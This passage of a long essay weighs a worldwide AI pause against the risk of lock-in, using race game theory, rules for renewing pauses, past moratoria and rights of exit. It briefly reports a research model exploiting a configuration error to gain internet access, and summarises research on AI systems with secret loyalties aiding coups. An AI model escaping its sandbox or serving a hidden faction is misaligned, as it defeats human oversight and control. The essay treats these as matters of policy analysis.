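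The later history of the Warring States shows why such institutions matter. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals, and according to the traditional account, its ruler had many of the other schools' books burned eight years later. The competition had rewarded the state that was best at conquest, and a defender of the long reflection could call this the kind of race to avoid. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after the conquest, and scholars recovered some of the books. A regime with the loyal machines that MacAskill describes might have lasted much longer.

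In the passage Schliesser quotes, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. He replies that AI would then be dangerous only as a result of something close to world peace. This point is more awkward for the defenders because, if he is right, coordination creates the risk of lock-in and rivalry protects against it.

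This is a good objection to that version of the argument, but MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a route to lock-in that requires no such agreement. If AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a single country or alliance with even a small lead could soon come to dominate the rest.

Political independence doesn't guarantee a variety of values either. There are nearly 200 sovereign states today, but many of their citizens watch the same films and want similar jobs. One commenter on Schliesser's post finds it strange to call the present an age of diverse values when capitalism dominates a single world economy and Western entertainment reaches almost everywhere, and thinks values varied much more before colonialism.

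Markets might preserve variety better than states do. A commenter on MacAskill's essay about viatopia suggested that governments could prevent any one company from monopolising superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and otherwise let the future emerge from what people choose to buy and sell. The commenter supported this with the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which describe how markets perform when there are no market failures.

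Another commenter replied that these theorems are weaker than people often think. The first is only that such markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones could be efficient. The second is that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way, but then the result may be due mostly to the redistribution. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was important.

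Markets would also need some of the coordination they are supposed to replace. A national government can break up a monopoly or tax a billionaire, but no equivalent authority exists over the great powers. Even a perfectly competitive auction of star systems could lock in the distribution of wealth on the day of the sale, and people not yet born could not bid. Still, an international agreement on monopolies would require far less power over ordinary life than a general pause.

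### When a promise is enough

The amount of authority needed to prevent a race depends on what the rivals want most. Some would prefer that everybody waited and race only because they fear being left behind, while others would race even if they knew everybody else was waiting.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to build superintelligence would be rivals of the more cautious kind. In their example, each country gets 10 if both wait, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it waits while the other races. The table shows the results for one country, and the other faces the same choice. The last row changes one number to describe a country that would rather win than have both wait.

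| What the country does | Result if the other side waits | Result if the other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It waits | 10 | 0 |
| It races, and prefers mutual restraint to winning | 2 | 1 |
| It races, and prefers winning to mutual restraint | 12 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 2, a country does best to wait as long as the other side waits. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Neither side gains by breaking an agreement the other keeps, so each mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping it. Inspectors may be able to provide that assurance even if they can only look and report, without the power to give orders.

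If a country gets 12 by racing while its rival waits, it does better by racing whatever the rival does. Both countries then race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 10 each they would get by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors cannot solve it alone, because a country that knows its rival is waiting can safely race ahead. Somebody has to impose a penalty for cheating that is larger than the 2 it would gain, or larger than 4 if cheats expect to be caught only half the time.

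It is also hard to punish someone who has just won control of the future. An enforcer would have to stop cheaters before they succeeded, which would take more surveillance and force. The critics' warnings about concentrated authority therefore apply much more strongly to a prisoner's dilemma than to a trust dilemma.

Even in a trust dilemma, the assurance a country needs before it waits can vary widely. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a country should wait if it thinks the other side has more than a one-in-nine chance of waiting, or about 11%. If being left behind were a catastrophe worth −90 instead of 0, the country would still prefer mutual restraint to winning, but it would need to be about 92% sure that the other side would wait.

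Katzke and Futerman illustrate this fear with an example. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will then go ahead. If inspections reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would wait.

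Countries dislike inspections because inspectors may discover other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman say arms control works best when the forbidden technology is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not spread throughout the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That may be too hopeful if, as Scher and colleagues expect, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power such a project needs.

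### Which game are the rivals playing?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the same model can produce either situation. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. If both countries go at a normal pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance to 80%. Speeding up is then worth

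0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24.

Speeding up also exposes both countries to dangers such as an AI system that nobody can control. If each country expects to lose more than 24 from this danger, they are in something like a trust dilemma. If each expects to lose less, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also depends on the size of the danger relative to the prize. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster cancels the attraction of winning, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Above 10%, each side would rather that nobody built superintelligence. If a disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. In this model, the fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think a race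 would be very dangerous even for the winner, so they also conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma.

This conclusion is less certain for lock-in than for an accident, because assurance works with rivals who fear each other's victory more than they want their own. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. But a group that made its own values permanent might regard that as the best possible result, and religious zealots could prefer it to any amount of shared reflection.

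MacAskill's suggestion of removing the prize for winning would help with either kind of rival. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, gives some idea of how much. If two evenly matched countries are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and the winner takes everything, the model's formula implies that an agreement to pause can hold only if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the loser could expect to get 30% of the value of winning, the figure falls to about 0.8. If the loser could expect 70%, neither country would gain by racing against a rival that paused, even if a disaster did no harm beyond the loss of the prize.

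A promise to share the gains could therefore partly replace an enforcer. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill similarly says that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. But rivals would have to believe that the winner would still share once it no longer needed them.

Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leading country pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the country behind sees its chance and races. This is a problem for MacAskill's idea that a country with a large lead could use it to slow down at the critical moment. The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players would make restraint harder. This matters for settling space, because many groups may eventually be able to launch ships.

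MacAskill regards an agreement to slow down AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks the United States and China would play it many times, because each would soon notice if the other sped up. This repetition could make restraint easier. For example, one country might promise to build only a certain number of power stations each year, keep the promise, and wait for the other to do the same.

But this game may end suddenly. Abraham and colleagues consider countries that choose a pace and keep to it until one of them succeeds. In the example above, suppose the harm from the shared danger is 10, so that speeding up alone has a net benefit of 24 − 10 = 14 if somebody succeeds in that round. When the chance of success in each round is 10%, the agreement holds if going at a normal pace brings other benefits worth at least about 1.6 more per round than speeding up alone. When the chance is 50%,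 those benefits must be worth at least 14 more. So an agreement may work for years and then fail just as success becomes likely.

All of these models treat a country as a single player, but its leaders may have their own reasons to race. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Most Americans could therefore lose out even if the United States won the race. A commenter on the forum post adds that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might prefer winning to mutual restraint, even if almost everyone else in the country preferred restraint.

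The same distinction helps clarify what enforcement should involve. In Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", enforced mostly by governments, above all those of the United States and China. Krueger thinks that without a change of course, human extinction is more likely than not. If both governments shared this view, they would have little reason to cheat each other and would need force mainly against companies and officials at home, whom ordinary laws and courts can already reach. If they did not share it, somebody would have to restrain the governments themselves.

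### Comparing the two risks

The running example of an irreversible project can now include both dangers. As before, waiting for a report that is right 90% of the time is worth 42, and *k* is the chance that whoever enforces a worldwide pause seizes control and imposes an outcome worth −60. Without a pause, separate governments may still hold the project back while they learn, but *p* is the chance that somebody locks in the same outcome first.

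If people learn equally well either way, the pause is worth 42 − 102*k* and openness is worth 42 − 102*p*. The difference between them is

102 × (*p* − *k*),

so the pause is better exactly when *k* is smaller than *p*. This is true for any accuracy at which waiting is worth more than −60. On these assumptions, to defend a pause one has to show that its enforcer is less likely to seize the future than the rivals it would restrain.

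But critics expect people to learn less under a pause. Suppose that the report is right only 70% of the time under a pause, which reduces the value of waiting to 26, and that the chance of capture is 10%. The pause is then worth

0.9 × 26 − 0.1 × 60 = 17.4.

Suppose that an open world has a more accurate report, right 90% of the time, but a 20% chance of a bad lock-in. It is worth

0.8 × 42 − 0.2 × 60 = 21.6.

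Openness is the better choice here even though it is twice as likely to end in disaster. A pause would be better if the chance of a bad lock-in without one were above about 24%. The table shows how this threshold depends on how well people learn during a pause, assuming that the chance of capture is 10% and that the report in an open world is right 90% of the time.

| Accuracy of the report under a pause | Value of the pause | Chance of a bad lock-in above which the pause is better |
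| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 17.4 | 24% |
| 80% | 24.6 | 17% |
| 90% | 31.8 | 10% |
| 100% | 39.0 | 3% |

The last row is for optimists who think people would reflect much better in a calm world than in a competitive one, and the first is for those who think calm would make people intellectually lazy.

Two complications make *k* larger than it may seem. First, *k* has to include the risk that a secret project breaks the pause and locks in a bad outcome, even if the enforcer behaves perfectly. Second, if the enforcer were one commission that could stop any country from doing anything irreversible, every country would have a strong reason to get control of it before its rivals did, and they might race to control its appointments instead.

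### Coups and summits

Nobody knows the values of *p* and *k*, but recent work suggests what they depend on. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Forethought summarises, identifies three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution. They could have secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

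Each of these would increase *p*, because a president or head of a company could use such systems even without a worldwide pause. They would also increase *k*, because an enforcer would probably rely on AI to monitor the world and might be the only body with access to the best systems. MacAskill himself warns that plans for a single AI project or a single leading country carry a strong risk of autocracy.

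Some remedies would reduce both risks. MacAskill suggests that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that several branches of government oversee it, and that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. These measures don't require anyone to stop other kinds of change, and Popper would have recognised them as balancing one power against another.

In autumn 2026, the United States and China took first steps towards agreement on AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes one result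 of the summit, a channel for discussing AI safety.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

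These events fit either version of the game. Rivals in a trust dilemma need something like a safety channel, which lets them explain an alarming event before the other side reacts. A country that wants to win would probably impose export controls, but a country might also want a lead so that it could be careful without falling behind. Statements in favour of restraint are very weak evidence, because even a government that intended to race would like its rival to wait. A government's invitation to inspect its data centres would be better evidence, because a government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to offer one.

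Human control of AI is also a different aim from preventing lock-in. It would rule out a constitution that machines enforced without taking orders from anyone, but a dictator who personally approved every order to an army of obedient robots would satisfy it. The pledge on military decisions therefore addresses only part of *p*, and does little about the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

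Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact that would call for human intervention, incident reports and independent safety checks. The reports and checks could give rival countries some of the assurance they need without giving anyone the power to halt change across the world. They might therefore reduce *p* with little effect on *k*, as long as a government cannot dismiss people for writing reports it dislikes.

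## Can a temporary pause be kept temporary?

The longer a worldwide pause lasts, the more chances somebody has to seize control of it. One solution is to start with a short pause and renew it only if people need more time. MacAskill has given a reason to fear such renewals and a reason to rely on them.

### Ten years or one month

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) presents both arguments. The argument for fear is lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. This can happen without a long-term plan, because a group might at first only make sure it stays in power, and lock in particular laws or values later.

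In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill explains why rulers would hold on to power. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and giving it up may seem reckless if fascists could take over next. Some of their methods would also have legitimate uses. For example, surveillance that protects a government from rebels could catch someone making a biological weapon.

The doubling greatly reduces the number of extensions that rulers need to prolong a pause. Ten terms that start at 10 years and double each time last 10,230 years in total. Rulers with a 90% chance of securing each of the nine extensions have a 39% chance of securing all nine. If every term lasted 10 years, they would need more than a thousand extensions to reach the same total, and at 90% each they would have practically no chance.

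In MacAskill's hopeful argument, the same process leads to viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. Suppose AI systems start to improve their successors very quickly, and the leading country pauses development for one month. At the end of the month, its officials may decide they need another, and perhaps several more after that. A one-month pause is much easier to obtain than one lasting decades, and the leading country could probably do it alone without losing its lead. At each renewal, the officials would also know more than anyone does today and have better AI advice.

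He also imagines a convention at which representatives of every country have one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. They would have to decide who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate. MacAskill thinks the whole process might take a few months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

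Jacob Watts, a commenter on the essay, doubts that the two processes are parallel. Rulers who want power go on wanting it, so one term can easily lead to the next. People who stop to think may change their minds, and they will keep extending the pause only if reflection convinces them they need more of it. Watts also points out that a constitution for a month, then one for a year, then longer ones, would bind the world for longer each time. On this view, MacAskill's hopeful example may itself describe gradual lock-in.

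This is a serious objection, because the two processes would look alike for the first few renewals. In both, the people in charge would say they needed more time. Outsiders could learn more by asking who loses if the pause is renewed. A country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so it has a reason to end the pause once it is no longer useful. If the whole world pauses, the leading country loses much less by renewing, and the pause may even protect its lead.

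Another commenter, OscarD, worries that people who want technology to advance faster may see a one-month pause as a slippery slope to an indefinite one. MacAskill does recommend the short pause partly because it could become long. OscarD does not think supporters should hide this, but expects it to make a coalition harder to build. A firm limit on the number of renewals would reassure opponents, but it would also rule out the pause MacAskill most wants, one that can last as long as people need.

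### Getting used to the wait

Hanson thinks a long pause might never end, either because people get used to it or because a rule requiring a strong consensus lets a small group keep it going. He expects many people would come to see a static world as proper and even ideal.

People do not always get used to restrictions. Many willingly obeyed the first covid lockdowns but resented the later ones. However, they could remember what life had been like a few months earlier. After several generations of a worldwide pause, nobody would remember anything else, and there would be no other country where people lived differently. Japan's long isolation ended after American warships arrived in 1853, but during a worldwide pause there would be no outside country to intervene.

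In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who opposes an indefinite pause on AI, suggested another reason a pause might not stay temporary. If computers and training methods kept improving during the pause, AI would become much more capable almost overnight when governments lifted it. The jump would be larger the longer they waited, so they might become increasingly reluctant to lift it. Barnett also doubted that anyone could strictly prove a new AI system safe. A pause that required such proof might therefore last for decades or even centuries.

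### A pause that could end at any time and never does

A simple model shows why it matters whether renewal gets easier. Suppose that a pause comes up for renewal at the end of every period, and that the chance of renewal is always *r*. Counting the first period, it will last on average for

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) periods.

If *r*, the chance that the pause is renewed each time, is 75%, the pause lasts four periods on average. If *r* is 90%, it lasts ten. For a pause with monthly renewals to last 10,000 years on average, *r* would have to be about 99.9992%. As long as *r* stays fixed below 100%, the pause is certain to end eventually.

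Now suppose that people get used to the pause, so that the chance of renewal rises from 3/4 to 8/9, then 15/16, and so on. The chance that the pause survives its first *n* renewals is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … × (1 − 1/(*n* + 1)²) = (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)).

As *n* grows, this falls towards one half but never goes below it. The pause therefore has a 50% chance of never ending, even though people could end it at every renewal.

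| Renewals | Chance of surviving them if *r* is always 3/4 | Chance if *r* rises as 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, … |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 5 | 24% | 58% |
| 10 | 6% | 55% |
| 100 | less than one in a trillion | 50.5% |

If the pause ends, it will probably end early. After ten renewals, it has an 11 in 12 chance of lasting forever.

Whether the pause could last forever depends on how fast the chance of ending it falls, just as Ord's existential security depends on how fast the risk of catastrophe falls. If the chance of ending the pause is 1/2 at the first renewal, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on, it falls too slowly. The chance that the pause survives *n* renewals is then 1/(*n* + 1), which falls to zero, so the pause is certain to end, although its average length is infinite.

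These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows how quickly people would get used to a pause. Still, supporters of a renewable pause often point out that people can stop it at any renewal, but that is very little evidence that they would. Supporters also need to explain what would prevent the chance of stopping from shrinking.

### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria are a pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974, a partial one on genetic screening in 2013, and one on gain-of-function research in 2014. His examples of indefinite bans are the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests and the moratoria in many countries on human cloning and heritable genome editing. The distinction is useful, but several of the cases do not fit it well.

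The pause in recombinant DNA research is the best example of a temporary pause. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller.

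The pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, lasted longer. The US government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. The policy it issued in July 2026 restricts funding for such work again. The case from 2013 was hardly a moratorium. The US drug regulator told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports based on DNA tests that it had not approved, and began approving some of them in 2015.

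Barnett's nuclear example is also misleading, because the temporary pause on testing failed and a narrower, permanent ban later replaced it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all their nuclear tests in November 1958, including underground ones. President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for one year and then renew the suspension year by year, much as MacAskill suggests for AI. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The permanent ban came from a new agreement, the treaty of 1963, which allowed underground tests.

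Many of the laws on cloning and heritable editing were permanent from the start. Britain, for instance, banned reproductive cloning in 2001 without a temporary pause first. The American restriction on trials of heritable changes to embryos is a better example of a temporary pause that became long-lasting. It is part of an annual spending law and lapses unless Congress renews it, but Congress keeps renewing it.

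Germany is Barnett's best example. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster began, Angela Merkel suspended for three months a recent decision to let German nuclear plants run for longer. By the end of June parliament had voted to close them all by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the pause partly returned the country to its earlier policy. Later parliaments were also free to reverse the decision.

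Whaling, which Barnett does not discuss, is closer to what Hanson fears. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to cut commercial catch limits to zero within a few years, and promised a full reassessment by 1990. The limits are still zero. Changing them takes three-quarters of the votes, so a minority can block any change. But Japan's 2018 proposal to allow some commercial whaling again lost by 41 votes to 27, so it would have failed under a simple-majority rule too. Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling the next year.

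Many governments first supported the moratorium because whales were becoming scarce, and some later came to believe that killing them for profit was wrong even if they were plentiful. An outsider can't easily tell whether this change was habit, as Hanson could call it, or moral progress, as MacAskill could, because in both cases people no longer want what they gave up.

These cases aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from them how often a temporary pause becomes permanent. They do suggest that it matters who has to give something up. The biologists and the nuclear powers had paused something they wanted to do themselves, and they later resumed it. Most of the governments that voted to keep the whaling moratorium had no whaling industry.

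### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI recently paused some of its work without setting an end date. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its monitors had found a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

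The pause depended on a condition, and in less than two weeks OpenAI decided it had met that condition. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described an earlier halt that year, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that, with no end date.

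Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes two similar measures at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. This waiting rule has no expiry date, but each delay ends automatically.

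OpenAI's quick return to work is weak evidence that a world regime would also end its pause, mainly because OpenAI has competitors. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relays the company's statement that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's leaders want shared safety standards, partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. A company has a strong reason to resume when its rivals keep working, and a worldwide pause is supposed to remove that pressure.

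OpenAI also had a definite fault to fix. Engineers can test whether they have closed a gap in a network, but no comparable test would show that humanity had finished thinking about what is valuable. The pause also lasted only 11 days, which is far too short for anyone to get used to a static world. At most, it is evidence about the first renewal in the model, under conditions that made the pause unusually easy to end.

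OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since proposed something closer to a world regime. Landymore reports that he wants to limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and that the limits could rise as human abilities grow and people become more confident in safety measures. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI did not explain how anyone would enforce its proposals. Such limits would stay in place until somebody was confident enough to raise them, so slow or overly cautious officials could prolong them by doing nothing.

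### Rules for ending a pause

Lawmakers can reverse that default by writing an expiry date into the law, so that the pause ends unless they vote to continue it. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Under a law with an expiry date, a group that wanted to make a pause permanent could not do so just by blocking a vote.

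But a pause that expires by default can still be renewed out of habit. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years. The tax still expires every April, and Parliament has renewed it each time. The government would find it extremely hard to manage without the money, and a society that had organised itself around a pause might depend on the pause in the same way.

A constitution can counteract habit by requiring a larger majority for each renewal. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60% of the members. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a steeper version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), in which the required majority rises in steps to 80%. Slightly more than a fifth of the members could then end the emergency by voting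 against renewal, which is almost the opposite of the veto that Hanson feared.

Governments may find a way around such a rule. During the covid pandemic, South Africa declared a state of disaster instead of a state of emergency. The law on disasters let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted two years. A rule about renewing a pause would therefore have to cover every other power that could produce the same result, including licensing schemes under which officials refuse every application. And if nearly everyone had come to love the static world, even an 80% majority for renewal would be easy to reach.

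Rising majorities also have a drawback, and how serious it is depends on what the pause prevents. If a fifth of the world's governments could end a ban on mirror bacteria, the ban would offer little protection. The rule is better suited to a broad pause. Governments could put the few acts that might cause a catastrophe under separate narrow bans, which would stay in force when the broad pause ended.

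The people who enforce a pause should not judge whether to renew it, for the same reason that they should not judge challenges to their own commission. But a separate body that can only give advice may achieve little. The whaling commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could safely catch. Their chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 because the commission had ignored their unanimous advice. The commission accepted the method the next year but has never used it to set a commercial quota.

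If a separate body could order renewals, somebody might capture it and prolong the pause indefinitely. It would be safer to let the body refuse a renewal but not impose one, so that a pause continued only if both the body and the legislature agreed. Anyone who captured the body could then end the pause too early, but could not prolong it without the legislature's agreement.

Review dates are the weakest of these safeguards. The whaling commission's 1990 deadline passed, and the moratorium stayed in place. A review is more useful if the enforcers have to say beforehand which findings would end the pause. Specifying those findings would be fairly easy for a fault in a computer network but very hard for a question about the meaning of life.

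Frequent renewal votes can end a pause too early. Suppose people need a ten-year pause and each renewal has a 99% chance of passing. With monthly renewals, the pause has only a 30% chance of surviving all 119 votes. With renewals every two years, it faces four votes and has a 96% chance, but an unnecessary pause may last almost two extra years. Whatever period lawmakers choose, they should not let it grow, because longer and longer terms would allow rulers to extend the pause indefinitely.

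Rules like these would suit a reflection of a few years, perhaps one in which AI did much of the thinking. They would almost never allow one of 10,000 years, because even a tiny chance of losing each renewal vote adds up over thousands of votes. Defenders who think humanity needs thousands of years would have to make the pause much harder to end, which would leave less protection against somebody who wanted to keep it for ever.

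## Rights to leave or opt out during a worldwide reflection

People who cannot end a pause by voting might still protect themselves by leaving it. Critics of the long reflection value the right to leave because it limits what rulers can do to their subjects, and MacAskill values it because it shows which societies people prefer. But a worldwide pause would apply everywhere on Earth. People could escape it by settling another star system, but that is one of the main acts the pause would postpone.

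### Exit and voice

If a bakery's bread gets worse, its customers can complain or shop elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called complaining *voice* and leaving *exit*, and in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) he applied the distinction to governments.

Being able to leave protects people who disagree with their rulers. Hirschman cites the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of Brazil. If a chief gave too many orders or kept too many women for himself, families would leave and join a band they thought better run, without having to overthrow him.

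Exit can also make rulers behave better. Montesquieu noticed that merchants could use bills of exchange, which are written orders for payment, to move their wealth out of a king's reach. He thought this forced kings to govern more wisely than they had intended. In the late 1950s about 15 in every thousand Irish residents emigrated each year. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 Ireland adopted an economic plan meant to give people reasons to stay. But the threat of exit does little to improve a government that can stop people from leaving. East Germany was also losing people, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in.

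Exit has drawbacks for those who stay behind. Many of the emigrants who left Europe for America were actual or potential socialists and reformers, and a study of Italy before the First World War found that higher emigration was associated with fewer socialist votes. The rich can also leave more easily than the poor. Hirschman warns that the rich can block fair taxes by threatening to take their money abroad.

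### Nozick's many utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick built a political ideal on exit in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine that they can create any world they like, including its inhabitants, and that each inhabitant can do the same and leave. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. As Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, Nozick uses stability as the test of a utopia, with members judging their world by their own standards.

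Because people differ so much, Nozick saw no reason to expect "one community which will serve as ideal for all people" (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). But people can form communities and join or leave them. He concluded that a minimal state, which protects people's rights and otherwise leaves them alone, would let monks, communists and artists all try out their own utopias.

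Bader points out that the test fails if moving is burdensome or if somebody forces people to stay. Suppose a woman would rate life in her own country at 60 and life abroad at 75, but the burden of moving would take 20 points off the second rating. She stays, and someone who only counts migrants will wrongly conclude that she prefers life in her own country.

### Kukathas's archipelago

Schliesser's objection about conscience draws on the work of Kukathas, who pictures a liberal society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Kukathas puts conscience first, so he allows communities to be quite illiberal as long as their members are free to leave. A monastery may demand obedience, for example, and a sect may forbid its members to read novels.

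It is less clear what a community owes to people who leave. In the 1960s a Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held all its property in common, expelled several members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the colony's assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused. Members could leave at any time, but had to give up everything they had worked for.

Nozick wanted a state to protect the right to leave. According to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas would rather do without the state, because it would have to decide what the right involves, as a Canadian court did, and its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus.

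The blogger Scott Alexander has imagined a world of small and very different nations with a central authority called UniGov. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov as having the narrow job of making sure that every nation lets people leave. It would need far less power than the enforcers of a general pause, but it would still have to settle cases like the Hutterites', and people could not leave UniGov itself.

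### MacAskill's migrants and charter cities

MacAskill wants many cultures and fairly free migration during the long reflection, so that people can compare different ways of life. In *What We Owe the Future*, he says faster growth or a higher birth rate does not make one society morally better than another. He gives migration more weight because, when people move to a society, their move is at least some evidence that it is better for them.

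He also suggests charter cities, which a government allows to run under different laws from the rest of the country. Quillette's *The Problems with Longtermism* (2022) quotes his proposal for Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist cities, which would let people "find out, empirically" which arrangement produces the best society. His example is Shenzhen, where China began to allow much freer markets around 1980 and average income rose two-hundredfold in forty years.

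Charter cities might help people who cannot migrate. Sagar (2016) cites a survey suggesting that 640 million adults would like to move to another country, mostly to North America or western Europe. Rich countries are unlikely to admit so many, but a charter city could offer some of them better institutions closer to home.

Matt Johnson, who wrote the Quillette review, doubts that such cities are compatible with democracy, and asks who would vote to become a subject of the anarchist experiment. He also says researchers can learn from history and existing countries without experimenting on anyone. His objection is weaker if only volunteers move in, as Nozick would have required. But volunteers have children, who did not choose to live there, and about 300,000 people already lived in the county that became Shenzhen. Millions more chose to move to Shenzhen, but they could not vote out the government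 that ran it. Schliesser notes that MacAskill praises this experiment without mentioning the massacre at Tiananmen Square.

Shenzhen is also a good example of how people's ability to leave can discipline rulers. Ezra Vogel's 2011 biography of Deng Xiaoping describes how officials in southern China complained to Deng in 1977 about young people fleeing to Hong Kong. Deng replied that the police and the army could not solve the problem, and that China had to improve life on its own side of the border. China's rulers might have taken much longer to reach this conclusion if they had controlled Hong Kong.

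Free migration and cultural diversity can also conflict. Somin (2021), in *Migration and Self-Determination*, attacks the argument that a nation may exclude migrants as a private club may exclude non-members. If he is right, people would have many more places to go, which is what MacAskill wants. But a small religious country that admitted everyone might soon resemble its neighbours. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, considers this the main problem in designing a world of many cultures. Open borders may let one culture absorb all the others, while closed borders trap people and keep out ideas that might help a community correct its mistakes.

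### Freeloaders and population caps

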